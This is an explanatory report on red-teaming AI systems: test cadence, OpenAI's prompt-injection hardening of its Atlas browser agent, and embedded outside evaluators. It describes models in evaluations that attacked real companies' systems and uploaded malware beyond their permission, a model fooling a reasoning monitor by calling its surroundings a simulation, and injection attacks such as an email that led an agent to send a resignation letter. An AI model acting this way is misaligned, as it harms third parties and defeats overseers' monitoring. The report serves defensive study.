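After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were told in the prompt to break into fictional computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and that they had no internet access. They did have access, because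 of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

- In four runs of one scenario, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available.
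- In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The average rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a poor guide to the risk because all six used environments from one supplier, and four were repeats of the same scenario. The risk was much higher in those environments and may have been close to zero in properly isolated ones.

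The first search also missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, and identified a fourth incident, the one involving the early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. That incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up no further cases of similar severity.

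Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because none had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on the real internet.

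OpenAI had a similar case in one of Irregular's environments. According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular traced its customers' incidents to the same underlying problem in one scenario. These cases differ from the Hugging Face break-in, according to the commentary, because the route to the internet was already open, whereas in the break-in OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown software flaws to get out.

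The two kinds of failure call for different precautions. A supplier can detect an open connection by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before the test begins. It can also check that no fictional target shares its name with a real one, and tell the model which systems it may attack. These steps would not stop agents that discover a new flaw. To guard against that, a developer needs several independent barriers and a person or program monitoring the test as it runs. Anthropic now says that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system its models run in.

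Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic tried several monitors on its records of the incidents. A new type that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour.

SC Media's commentary also recommends that suppliers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, its actual network access, the permitted targets and the safeguards in use. If someone later discovers a fault, the supplier can identify the affected runs and warn the customers involved. This record might have prevented the gap in Anthropic's first search, because it would have listed which runs had internet access.

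Stricter isolation also makes a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger. A developer could compromise by allowing a few approved services, but an agent might escape through any of them. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service the company had provided for installing software.

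## How often testing is repeated

A red team's results apply to the version it attacked and the attacks it knew at the time, and both go out of date. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a system's performance can decline even without an update, because real-world conditions drift from those in the training data. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, conclude that red teaming must be repeated in cycles, especially after a structural change to the application.

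| Cadence | When tests happen | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | Once, usually before release | Anything that changes afterwards |
| Periodic | At fixed intervals | Flaws that appear soon after a test, until the next one |
| Event-triggered | After set events, such as a new model version | Flaws that arise without any listed event |
| Continuous | Daily or more often, run by programs | Flaws that the programs cannot find |

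Periodic intervals vary widely, from the quarterly contests that Gray Swan plans to the three-year cycle in EU financial law.

### What "continuous" means

Computer security has an established term, "continuous automated red teaming", for programs that assess defences in real time. In AI, "continuous" can refer to at least three practices:

- **Every code change.** A set of attacks runs automatically whenever a programmer submits a change. It has to finish quickly, so it is usually a short replay. Strictly speaking, this is event-triggered testing with very frequent events.
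- **Every night.** A longer run attacks the latest version while the staff are away, which leaves time to search for new attacks.
- **Live.** Staff monitor the product for real attacks, and programs imitate and vary what they find. Monitoring alone is not red teaming, because it only waits for somebody else to attack.

A nightly run can replay known attacks or search for new ones. A nightly replay helps catch old attacks that an update has made possible again. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI both replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

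The two methods can give different results for the same model. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the later Gray Swan contest against GPT-5.6, none worked, although a judge had wrongly marked one as a success. When their attacker GPT-Red searched for new attacks in the same kind of scenario, it succeeded in just under 4 per cent of attempts. A team that only replayed the human attacks would have missed this weakness, however often it repeated the test. The 4 per cent rate may understate the risk from other attackers, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and overstate the risk in the finished product, because the test left out the safeguards around the model.

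### How long a flaw stays unfound

Suppose a team tests every *T* days, and each test has an independent probability *d* of finding a particular flaw. If the flaw appears at a random moment between two tests, the next test comes *T*/2 days later on average. Each test that misses the flaw adds another *T* days. The team needs 1/*d* tests on average, so the expected time until discovery is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

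Three invented cases show how the interval and the quality of the test trade off.

| Test | *T* | *d* | Average time unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough yearly test | 365 days | 0.8 | 274 days |
| Smaller test every 90 days | 90 days | 0.6 | 105 days |
| Daily automated test | 1 day | 0.05 | 19.5 days |

The daily test has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw each day, but it still finds it about 14 times sooner than the yearly test. The yearly test would do better only if that daily chance fell below 0.4 per cent.

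Running the yearly test more often helps more than improving it. A perfect yearly test would still leave the flaw unfound for about 183 days on average. The original test, which has an 80 per cent chance of finding the flaw each time, would take an average of 137 days if the team ran it every six months.

Some flaws last much longer than the average. Daily testing would miss about 5 per cent of flaws for more than 60 days, and the first yearly test would miss one in five, which would then last more than a year.

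The formula also covers only the time until a flaw is discovered, but users remain exposed until the developer repairs it. If every repair takes 60 days, the average exposure rises to 334 days with yearly testing and 79.5 days with daily testing. Exposure is then only about four times as long with yearly testing, so a company that repairs flaws slowly gains proportionally less from testing every day.

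### Why repeated runs are not independent

The formula assumes that every test has a fresh chance of finding the flaw. If a fixed suite contains no attack that can expose the flaw, *d* = 0 however often the suite runs. For example, if the email assistant's team replays its twelve successful messages every night, even ten years of clean reports won't show that an instruction hidden in a calendar invitation also works.

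Search programs are also bad at finding some kinds of flaw. Suppose a program has a 9.9 per cent chance per night of finding each of the easier half of the flaws and a 0.1 per cent chance of finding each of the harder half. The average chance is 5 per cent, but the easier flaws go unfound for about 10 days and the harder ones for about 1,000. The average time unfound is therefore about 505 days, compared with 19.5 if every flaw had a 5 per cent chance. A yearly test by people with an 80 per cent chance of finding each of the harder flaws would find those much sooner.

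Automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. In early experiments, an attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained against a single defending model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), other recent methods counter repetition by encouraging varied wording, but a reworded attack may still depend on the same trick. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore treats coverage, the number of distinct working ways to build an attack, as a goal separate from the success rate.

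A series of clean results may therefore show only that the attacker has no new attacks to try. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports that hand-written injections against browser agents failed in all 20 attempts on each model, and that a lightweight automated attacker also failed. It notes that a fully trained attacker with far more queries might still succeed. Even for the hand-written attacks, 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. A team can estimate *d* for its own program by planting known flaws in a test copy and counting how many nights it takes to find them, though the estimate applies only to flaws like the planted ones.

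Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Srivastava and colleagues note that an attack success rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging several runs. If a team makes 200 attempts a night and the true rate is 6 per cent, the measured rate will fall between about 3 and 9 per cent on about 95 per cent of nights. If the team investigates every result outside that range, chance alone will cause about 18 investigations a year.

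### Events that should trigger a new test

The table applies five common triggers to the email assistant.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Earlier repairs may no longer work, and the model may have new weaknesses | All known attacks, then a new search |
| New tool, such as file deletion | An injected instruction can do more damage | Attacks that try to misuse the tool |
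| New data source, such as a shared calendar | Attackers have another place to hide instructions | Injections through that source |
| New or altered safeguard | It may stop only familiar wording, or block ordinary mail | A search against the safeguard, and a sample of ordinary mail |
| Newly published attack | Outsiders can copy a method the team has never tried | The attack itself, then variations on it |

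Testers need to search for new attacks on a new model as well as replay old ones, because attacks that work on one model do not always work on another. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks often depended on weaknesses of the model they were written for, so old attacks could fail against a new model with different weaknesses.

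A company knows when it adds a tool, but it may not notice every event that calls for a new test. If it rents its model, the supplier may update the model without telling the company. Someone also has to follow reports of new attacks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looked like a routine message about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the user's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

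Small changes can also add up, even if no single one seems to justify a test. The team can guard against this by setting a maximum time between tests, for example by testing after every listed event and at least every 90 days.

### The EU Code and the Illinois audit

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses both events and intervals to determine when testing is repeated. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, defined for example by time, computing power used in training or stage of development. They must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. New tools or a serious incident could provide such grounds. If the reason for the new assessment is a change the developer is making, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

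A developer must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. But a new attack can make an unchanged model less safe, and the developer would then reassess the model only if it recognised that the attack undermines its earlier reasoning.

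Illinois requires some AI developers to undergo a yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, such a developer must hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance with the act and its internal controls. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the scope more narrowly, as compliance with the act's requirements for a safety framework. Neither account mentions a duty for the auditor to attack the model, so the yearly audit does not amount to yearly red teaming.

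The law comes closer to event-triggered testing in its rules on new models. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the developer's framework to cover how it decides that a model is "substantially modified" enough to trigger this duty. The framework must also cover any criteria for updating it, and the developer must review it at least once a year. A developer therefore has some freedom to choose its own trigger. The auditor can check whether the developer followed its stated rule, but a high threshold could leave many changes without a new report.

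### OpenAI's attacks on its browser agent

OpenAI's work on ChatGPT Atlas is one of the better documented continuous programmes, although nearly all of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). In agent mode, the model could click and type on web pages for the user, and any page or email it read could contain a prompt injection.

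OpenAI had worked on defences long before it launched ChatGPT Atlas, but users were sharing successful attacks within two days of the launch. Fortune (2025) described one that hid a "copy to clipboard" command behind a button on a web page. An agent that clicked the button could unknowingly replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which the user might later paste. On 28 October, OpenAI announced in its release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, that agent tasks would use a separate clipboard. The notes do not mention the attack, but the change should stop it.

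OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes how the programme worked:

1. An attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning tests and revises injections in a simulator, which returns a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions.
2. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent on successful attacks, giving priority to those that the current agent fails to resist.
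3. Staff use the same records to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards.

OpenAI can also give the program real attackers' methods to imitate. The program has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users.

In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email, followed its instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter, and never wrote the reply.

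OpenAI reports that the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in external reports. In response to one new class of attacks, OpenAI released a security update that gave all Atlas users a retrained agent and strengthened the safeguards around it.

The post does not give success rates, the number of flaws found or the time between runs, so nobody outside OpenAI can estimate *T* or *d* for the programme, or work out how long the new class of attacks had been possible. The December release notes do not mention the security update.

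The notes have 18 dated entries between 21 October 2025 and 10 March 2026, about one every eight days. A team that tested every 90 days would have gone roughly ten updates between tests. Many of the updates only fixed bugs or rearranged tabs, but some affected the agent. In February, OpenAI made it more persistent at tedious tasks such as going through hundreds of emails, and reading more emails makes it more likely to encounter a malicious one.

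OpenAI has since changed its defences, its attacker and the product. In March 2026 it put more emphasis on limiting the damage when an injection succeeds. One safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether the agent would send information from a conversation to an outside party. If so, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This also protects against attacks that testing has not found, but only if they try to send information out.

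By July, OpenAI had trained GPT-Red, whose practice scenarios included browser agents like the one in Atlas. An early version produced text that imitated a model's own reasoning, which could make the model follow the attacker's instructions as if they were its own conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that repeated attack and retraining can greatly reduce a known weakness. Such retraining also makes stored tests less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97 per cent on several of OpenAI's older prompt injection benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

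OpenAI's Atlas browser lasted less than a year. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was discontinuing it, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said it would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI moved the agent's functions into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and added support for downloads. The Atlas agent could not download files at launch, so tests of that version could not show whether a malicious download would hijack its successor.

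## Outside evaluators who work inside a developer

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Such an evaluator could check OpenAI's account of its Atlas testing against the company's own records.

Outside evaluators seldom worked inside a developer before 2026. Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI let outside teams test early checkpoints before release, and for GPT-5 these tests covered subjects from hacking to deception. But outside teams often had a week or less, mostly just queried the model, and stopped testing when it was released.

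METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* moved away from this pattern. METR assessed companies instead of single models, and it plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of model releases. It asked whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. The answer depends on what the agents can do, whether they might try it, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. Someone who only queries a model learns little about those safeguards. METR's assessment drew partly on an embedded red-teaming exercise.

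After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026). They were investigating a failure that had already happened, whereas embedded red teamers look for failures in advance.

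### Embedded work on the five axes

| Axis | Embedded evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access | Black-box to white-box, plus internal code, documents and staff |
| Performer | An outside organisation, usually on the developer's premises and computers |
| Automation | Mixed: people interview staff and read documents, and programs help to search records |
| Lifecycle stage | Mainly training and internal deployment |
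| Cadence | Mostly single engagements of a few weeks or months |

"Embedded" describes the performer and reveals little about access to the model. At OpenAI, Apollo Research and METR can query checkpoints and read records of training, which counts as black-box access however long they stay. Being embedded mostly gives them more information and time. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which requires white-box access. In January, Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluators piloting such access on a closed model, so Goodfire's work may be one of the first cases.

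### The METR and Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried this arrangement at OpenAI with one researcher each. A Reuters story on CNA describes the conditions. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices, which "never left the premises", and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

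The evaluators examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, as it existed on or before 21 July, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. OpenAI was also expanding the system while they worked, so their results may not hold for the current version.

The dates include 16 weekdays, fewer than the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example. Two people could have put in about 32 working days between them. They found new weaknesses in this time, which suggests that the access was useful. But no second team did the same task without the code, so the pilot can't show how much the access added.

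### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the newsletter thezvi quote the announcement at length. In the table, "misaligned" describes behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions.

| Organisation | What it examines | Length | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
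| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions and flagged behaviour, approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
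| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

Apollo has by far the largest known allotment of time. Six people working for four months put in about 500 working days, roughly sixteen times as many as the summer pilot allowed. They will assess four claims:

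1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The claims need different evidence. Apollo can test the second by attacking a model, but for the third it needs records of what employees' agents did. Even if it reads 3,000 randomly chosen records and finds no attempt at subversion, there could still be nearly a thousand attempts in a million sessions. Apollo could find rare attempts faster by starting with the records that OpenAI's monitors flagged, but it would then miss any that the monitors missed, which are the subject of the fourth claim.

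METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledges, in a footnote that thezvi quotes, that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope as of November.

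Transluce's work is closer to an audit than to red teaming, because it reviews tests that OpenAI has already run. In 2027, Transluce also hopes to examine how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether to release a model. Goodfire will help OpenAI find and correct faults during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Thezvi compares this to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less independent evidence than the other three agreements.

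None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. This matters because some of the failures before the Hugging Face break-in were human. An evaluator who studied only the models would not have learned that on-call staff had advised against stopping the test.

### Anthropic, Accenture and METR

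Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

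Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Even if Anthropic paid Accenture the same fee whatever the evaluation found, a damaging report could put the joint business at risk, and that business may be worth more than the fee. The two outsourced testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had much less at stake but still felt pressure to go easy on clients. Readers would have more reason to trust a favourable report from an evaluator that had no other business with Anthropic, though none of this shows that Accenture would hide a finding.

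Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

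METR has the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. In mid-October, Anthropic described its other partnerships as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR's, so the first evaluator it named was not the first to get employee-level access.

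METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 still followed the older pattern. METR worked unpaid and assessed only whether the model could speed up AI research, not whether it followed its developers' intentions. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

Anthropic compares the new arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

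Krell draws on experience of security audits and offers no measurements, but the volume of records supports him. When Anthropic searched for incidents like its three break-ins, a first scan left 9.2 million records to review. Six people each reading one record a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 13 working years to finish. Embedded evaluators therefore have to sample the records or let a model read most of them. If they use the developer's own model, they depend on the system they came to examine.

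### Redactions and publication

Embedded evaluators see far more than they can publish. The terms differ most in whether they may tell readers that something is missing.

| Arrangement | What the developer may keep from the public | May evaluators disclose that? |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Sensitive information, and everything beyond a broad summary | Not independently, in the case of redactions |
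| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Yes, with the effect on the conclusion |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Not stated |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Yes, and they may dispute the redaction |

After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a general post. METR and Redwood explained that they had never intended the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is reasonable, because a detailed list of gaps would help anyone who wanted to evade the monitoring. But a reader of the post can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation handled this better by stating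 at the start that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

Apollo Research negotiated a similar right, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and treats as essential to the agreement. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims, and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions.

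A stricter rule applies to information from conversations with staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI considerable control over facts that only its employees know.

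At Anthropic, METR can publish its findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly contest them without revealing the withheld details. Reuters reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though a source told the news agency that Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

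### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

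OpenAI's rules for Apollo are much tighter. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Formal conversations are put on record. Von Arx also objects that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

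OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers intensified this dispute. All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators. According to the newsletter thezvi, the ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The newsletter takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The three researchers argue that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company is retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

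Whichever side is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with outsiders. A list of approved contacts might reassure some of them by making clear who has permission to talk. But it also lets managers know whom the evaluators are talking to, so an employee with a complaint about those managers may keep quiet. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would address this problem more directly.

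### Is this employee-level access?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. The phrase is vague because large companies do not give every employee access to everything. A fair test is whether a limit on an evaluator's access would also apply to an employee doing similar work.

By that test, Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close. It models METR's access on that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although the ban on model architecture could matter if a risk depends on how a model is built. OpenAI's agreements fall well short, because an employee investigating misalignment could presumably use Slack, speak to colleagues without prior approval and follow a suspicious result from one training run to another. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*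 (2026) reports that Transluce said its own pilot was not comparable to employee-level access.

OpenAI's announcement refers to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed in September. OpenAI says it agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The four agreements plausibly meet that commitment, because an assessor can be independent without being embedded. The accord is voluntary, so the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders examine.

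The companies set limits mainly to protect their secrets. They worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals; METR, for example, now has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. The information that matters most for safety may also be the most valuable. If a reward scheme makes a model better at programming but also teaches it to cheat, the scheme is both a trade secret and the cause of the risk. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility.

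OpenAI also points out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators are getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

Secrecy explains some of the limits better than others. Company computers and supervised visits make leaks less likely without restricting what evaluators may investigate. Restricting evaluators to one training run also reduces what could leak, but it keeps them from checking whether a problem occurs in other runs.

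Apollo raised this objection publicly in early December. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that, according to Chen, the evaluators have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, that they have contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were under way.

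The two accounts are compatible because the largest run may contain an enormous amount of material and still be one part of one model's training. That material could support a conclusion about the incentives in that run, but not about other training stages or what models did when employees used them. If Apollo gets nothing more, it can properly assess only part of its first claim and perhaps some of the second and fourth. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

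Neither side has publicly named a request for access that OpenAI refused, so the limit on access is still unclear. Infobae found no date for Apollo's final report.

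## Combining the axes in one programme

A developer's choice on one of the five axes limits the choices on the others. For example, a team with black-box access cannot run a gradient-based attack on its target.

### Which combinations are possible

| Combination | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack computed on the target, with black-box access | Impossible | The calculation needs the weights |
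| Any attack on a model at the design stage | Impossible | No model exists yet |
| Unannounced test, before launch, of the staff who monitor the live product | Impossible | They have nothing to monitor yet |
| Large nightly tests by people alone | Rare | Wages |
| Public competition with white-box access to a closed model | Rare | Any of several hundred entrants could leak the weights |
| White-box access for a test of one week | Rare, and mostly wasted | Setting up the tools may take the whole week |

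The impossible combinations are impossible because something the test needs is missing, such as a model or its weights. The rare ones are rare because of money and trust, so they can become more common if circumstances change. For example, a competition on an open-weight model can give every entrant access to the model's internals. Embedded evaluation was also rare until 2026.

Continuous testing needs automation because of the volume. If each attempt took two minutes by hand, a nightly run of 10,000 would need about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. One tester could try a few dozen messages every night, but would probably run out of ideas within weeks.

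A short schedule limits the value of deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access. Suppose a team has five days, and its tools take one day to set up for black-box testing and four for white-box testing. If it chooses white-box testing, it has one day left to look for flaws instead of four.

Some choices make others easier. A developer that doesn't want to share design documents could give testers deeper access to the model instead. A developer that has already granted grey-box access can often add information about the model at little extra risk.

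A company without white-box access may not lose much. In the operations that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, simple techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, which also take a lot of computing power.

### A programme for a refund agent

A hypothetical online retailer is building a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $200 without human approval. The company rents the model from a supplier but owns the software around it, including the refund tool. Its testers can therefore read all the application's code but have only black-box access to the model.

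Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to start from the damage a system could do and work backwards to the attacks. Here, the agent could pay fraudsters or send one customer's address to another. It could also fail without an attacker, for example by refusing a valid claim because the customer wrote in broken English.

The company has 200 working days of testing to spend in the first year, and divides them among six engagements.

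| Engagement | Access | Performer | Automation | Stage | Cadence | Question it answers | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Plans and application code | In-house | Manual | Design | Once | What could an attacker do who controlled the agent? | How easily an attacker could gain control |
| Two expert tests | Black-box for the model, white-box for the application | Two outside teams, working separately | People with tools | Before release | Once | What kinds of failure are there? | Anything that changes after launch |
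| Automated search | Black-box, on a staging copy | In-house | Attacker model | Before and after release | Nightly | How many variations of a known trick work? | Failures that nobody set as a goal |
| Replay suite | Black-box, on a staging copy | In-house | Fixed set of attacks | Before and after release | After every change | Has an old flaw come back? | New attacks |
| Bug bounty | A customer's account | The public | Each hunter's choice | After release | Always open | What do strangers find? | How often attacks fail |
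| Fraud drill | A customer's account | Hired testers | Manual | After release, on the live system | Yearly, unannounced | How soon do staff notice and stop a fraud? | Flaws that the drill does not use |

The design review comes first because its findings are the easiest to act on. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend assuming that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output. The reviewers therefore ask what the refund tool would do if the agent sent it the worst possible request. They find that the tool would pay any bank account the agent specifies, so the engineers restrict refunds to the card used for the order.

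A fraudster could still keep the goods and get the money back. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security work as making an attack cost more than it earns. If a working email takes 20 hours to develop, a single $200 refund is hardly worth the effort, but using the same email on a hundred orders would bring in $20,000. The company therefore also limits the total the agent can refund in a day.

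The nightly search runs on a staging copy because an attack on the live system would pay out real money. The fraud drill has to use the live system, since the staff who review refunds don't work on the copy. The company agrees in advance on a maximum loss and on who can stop the drill.

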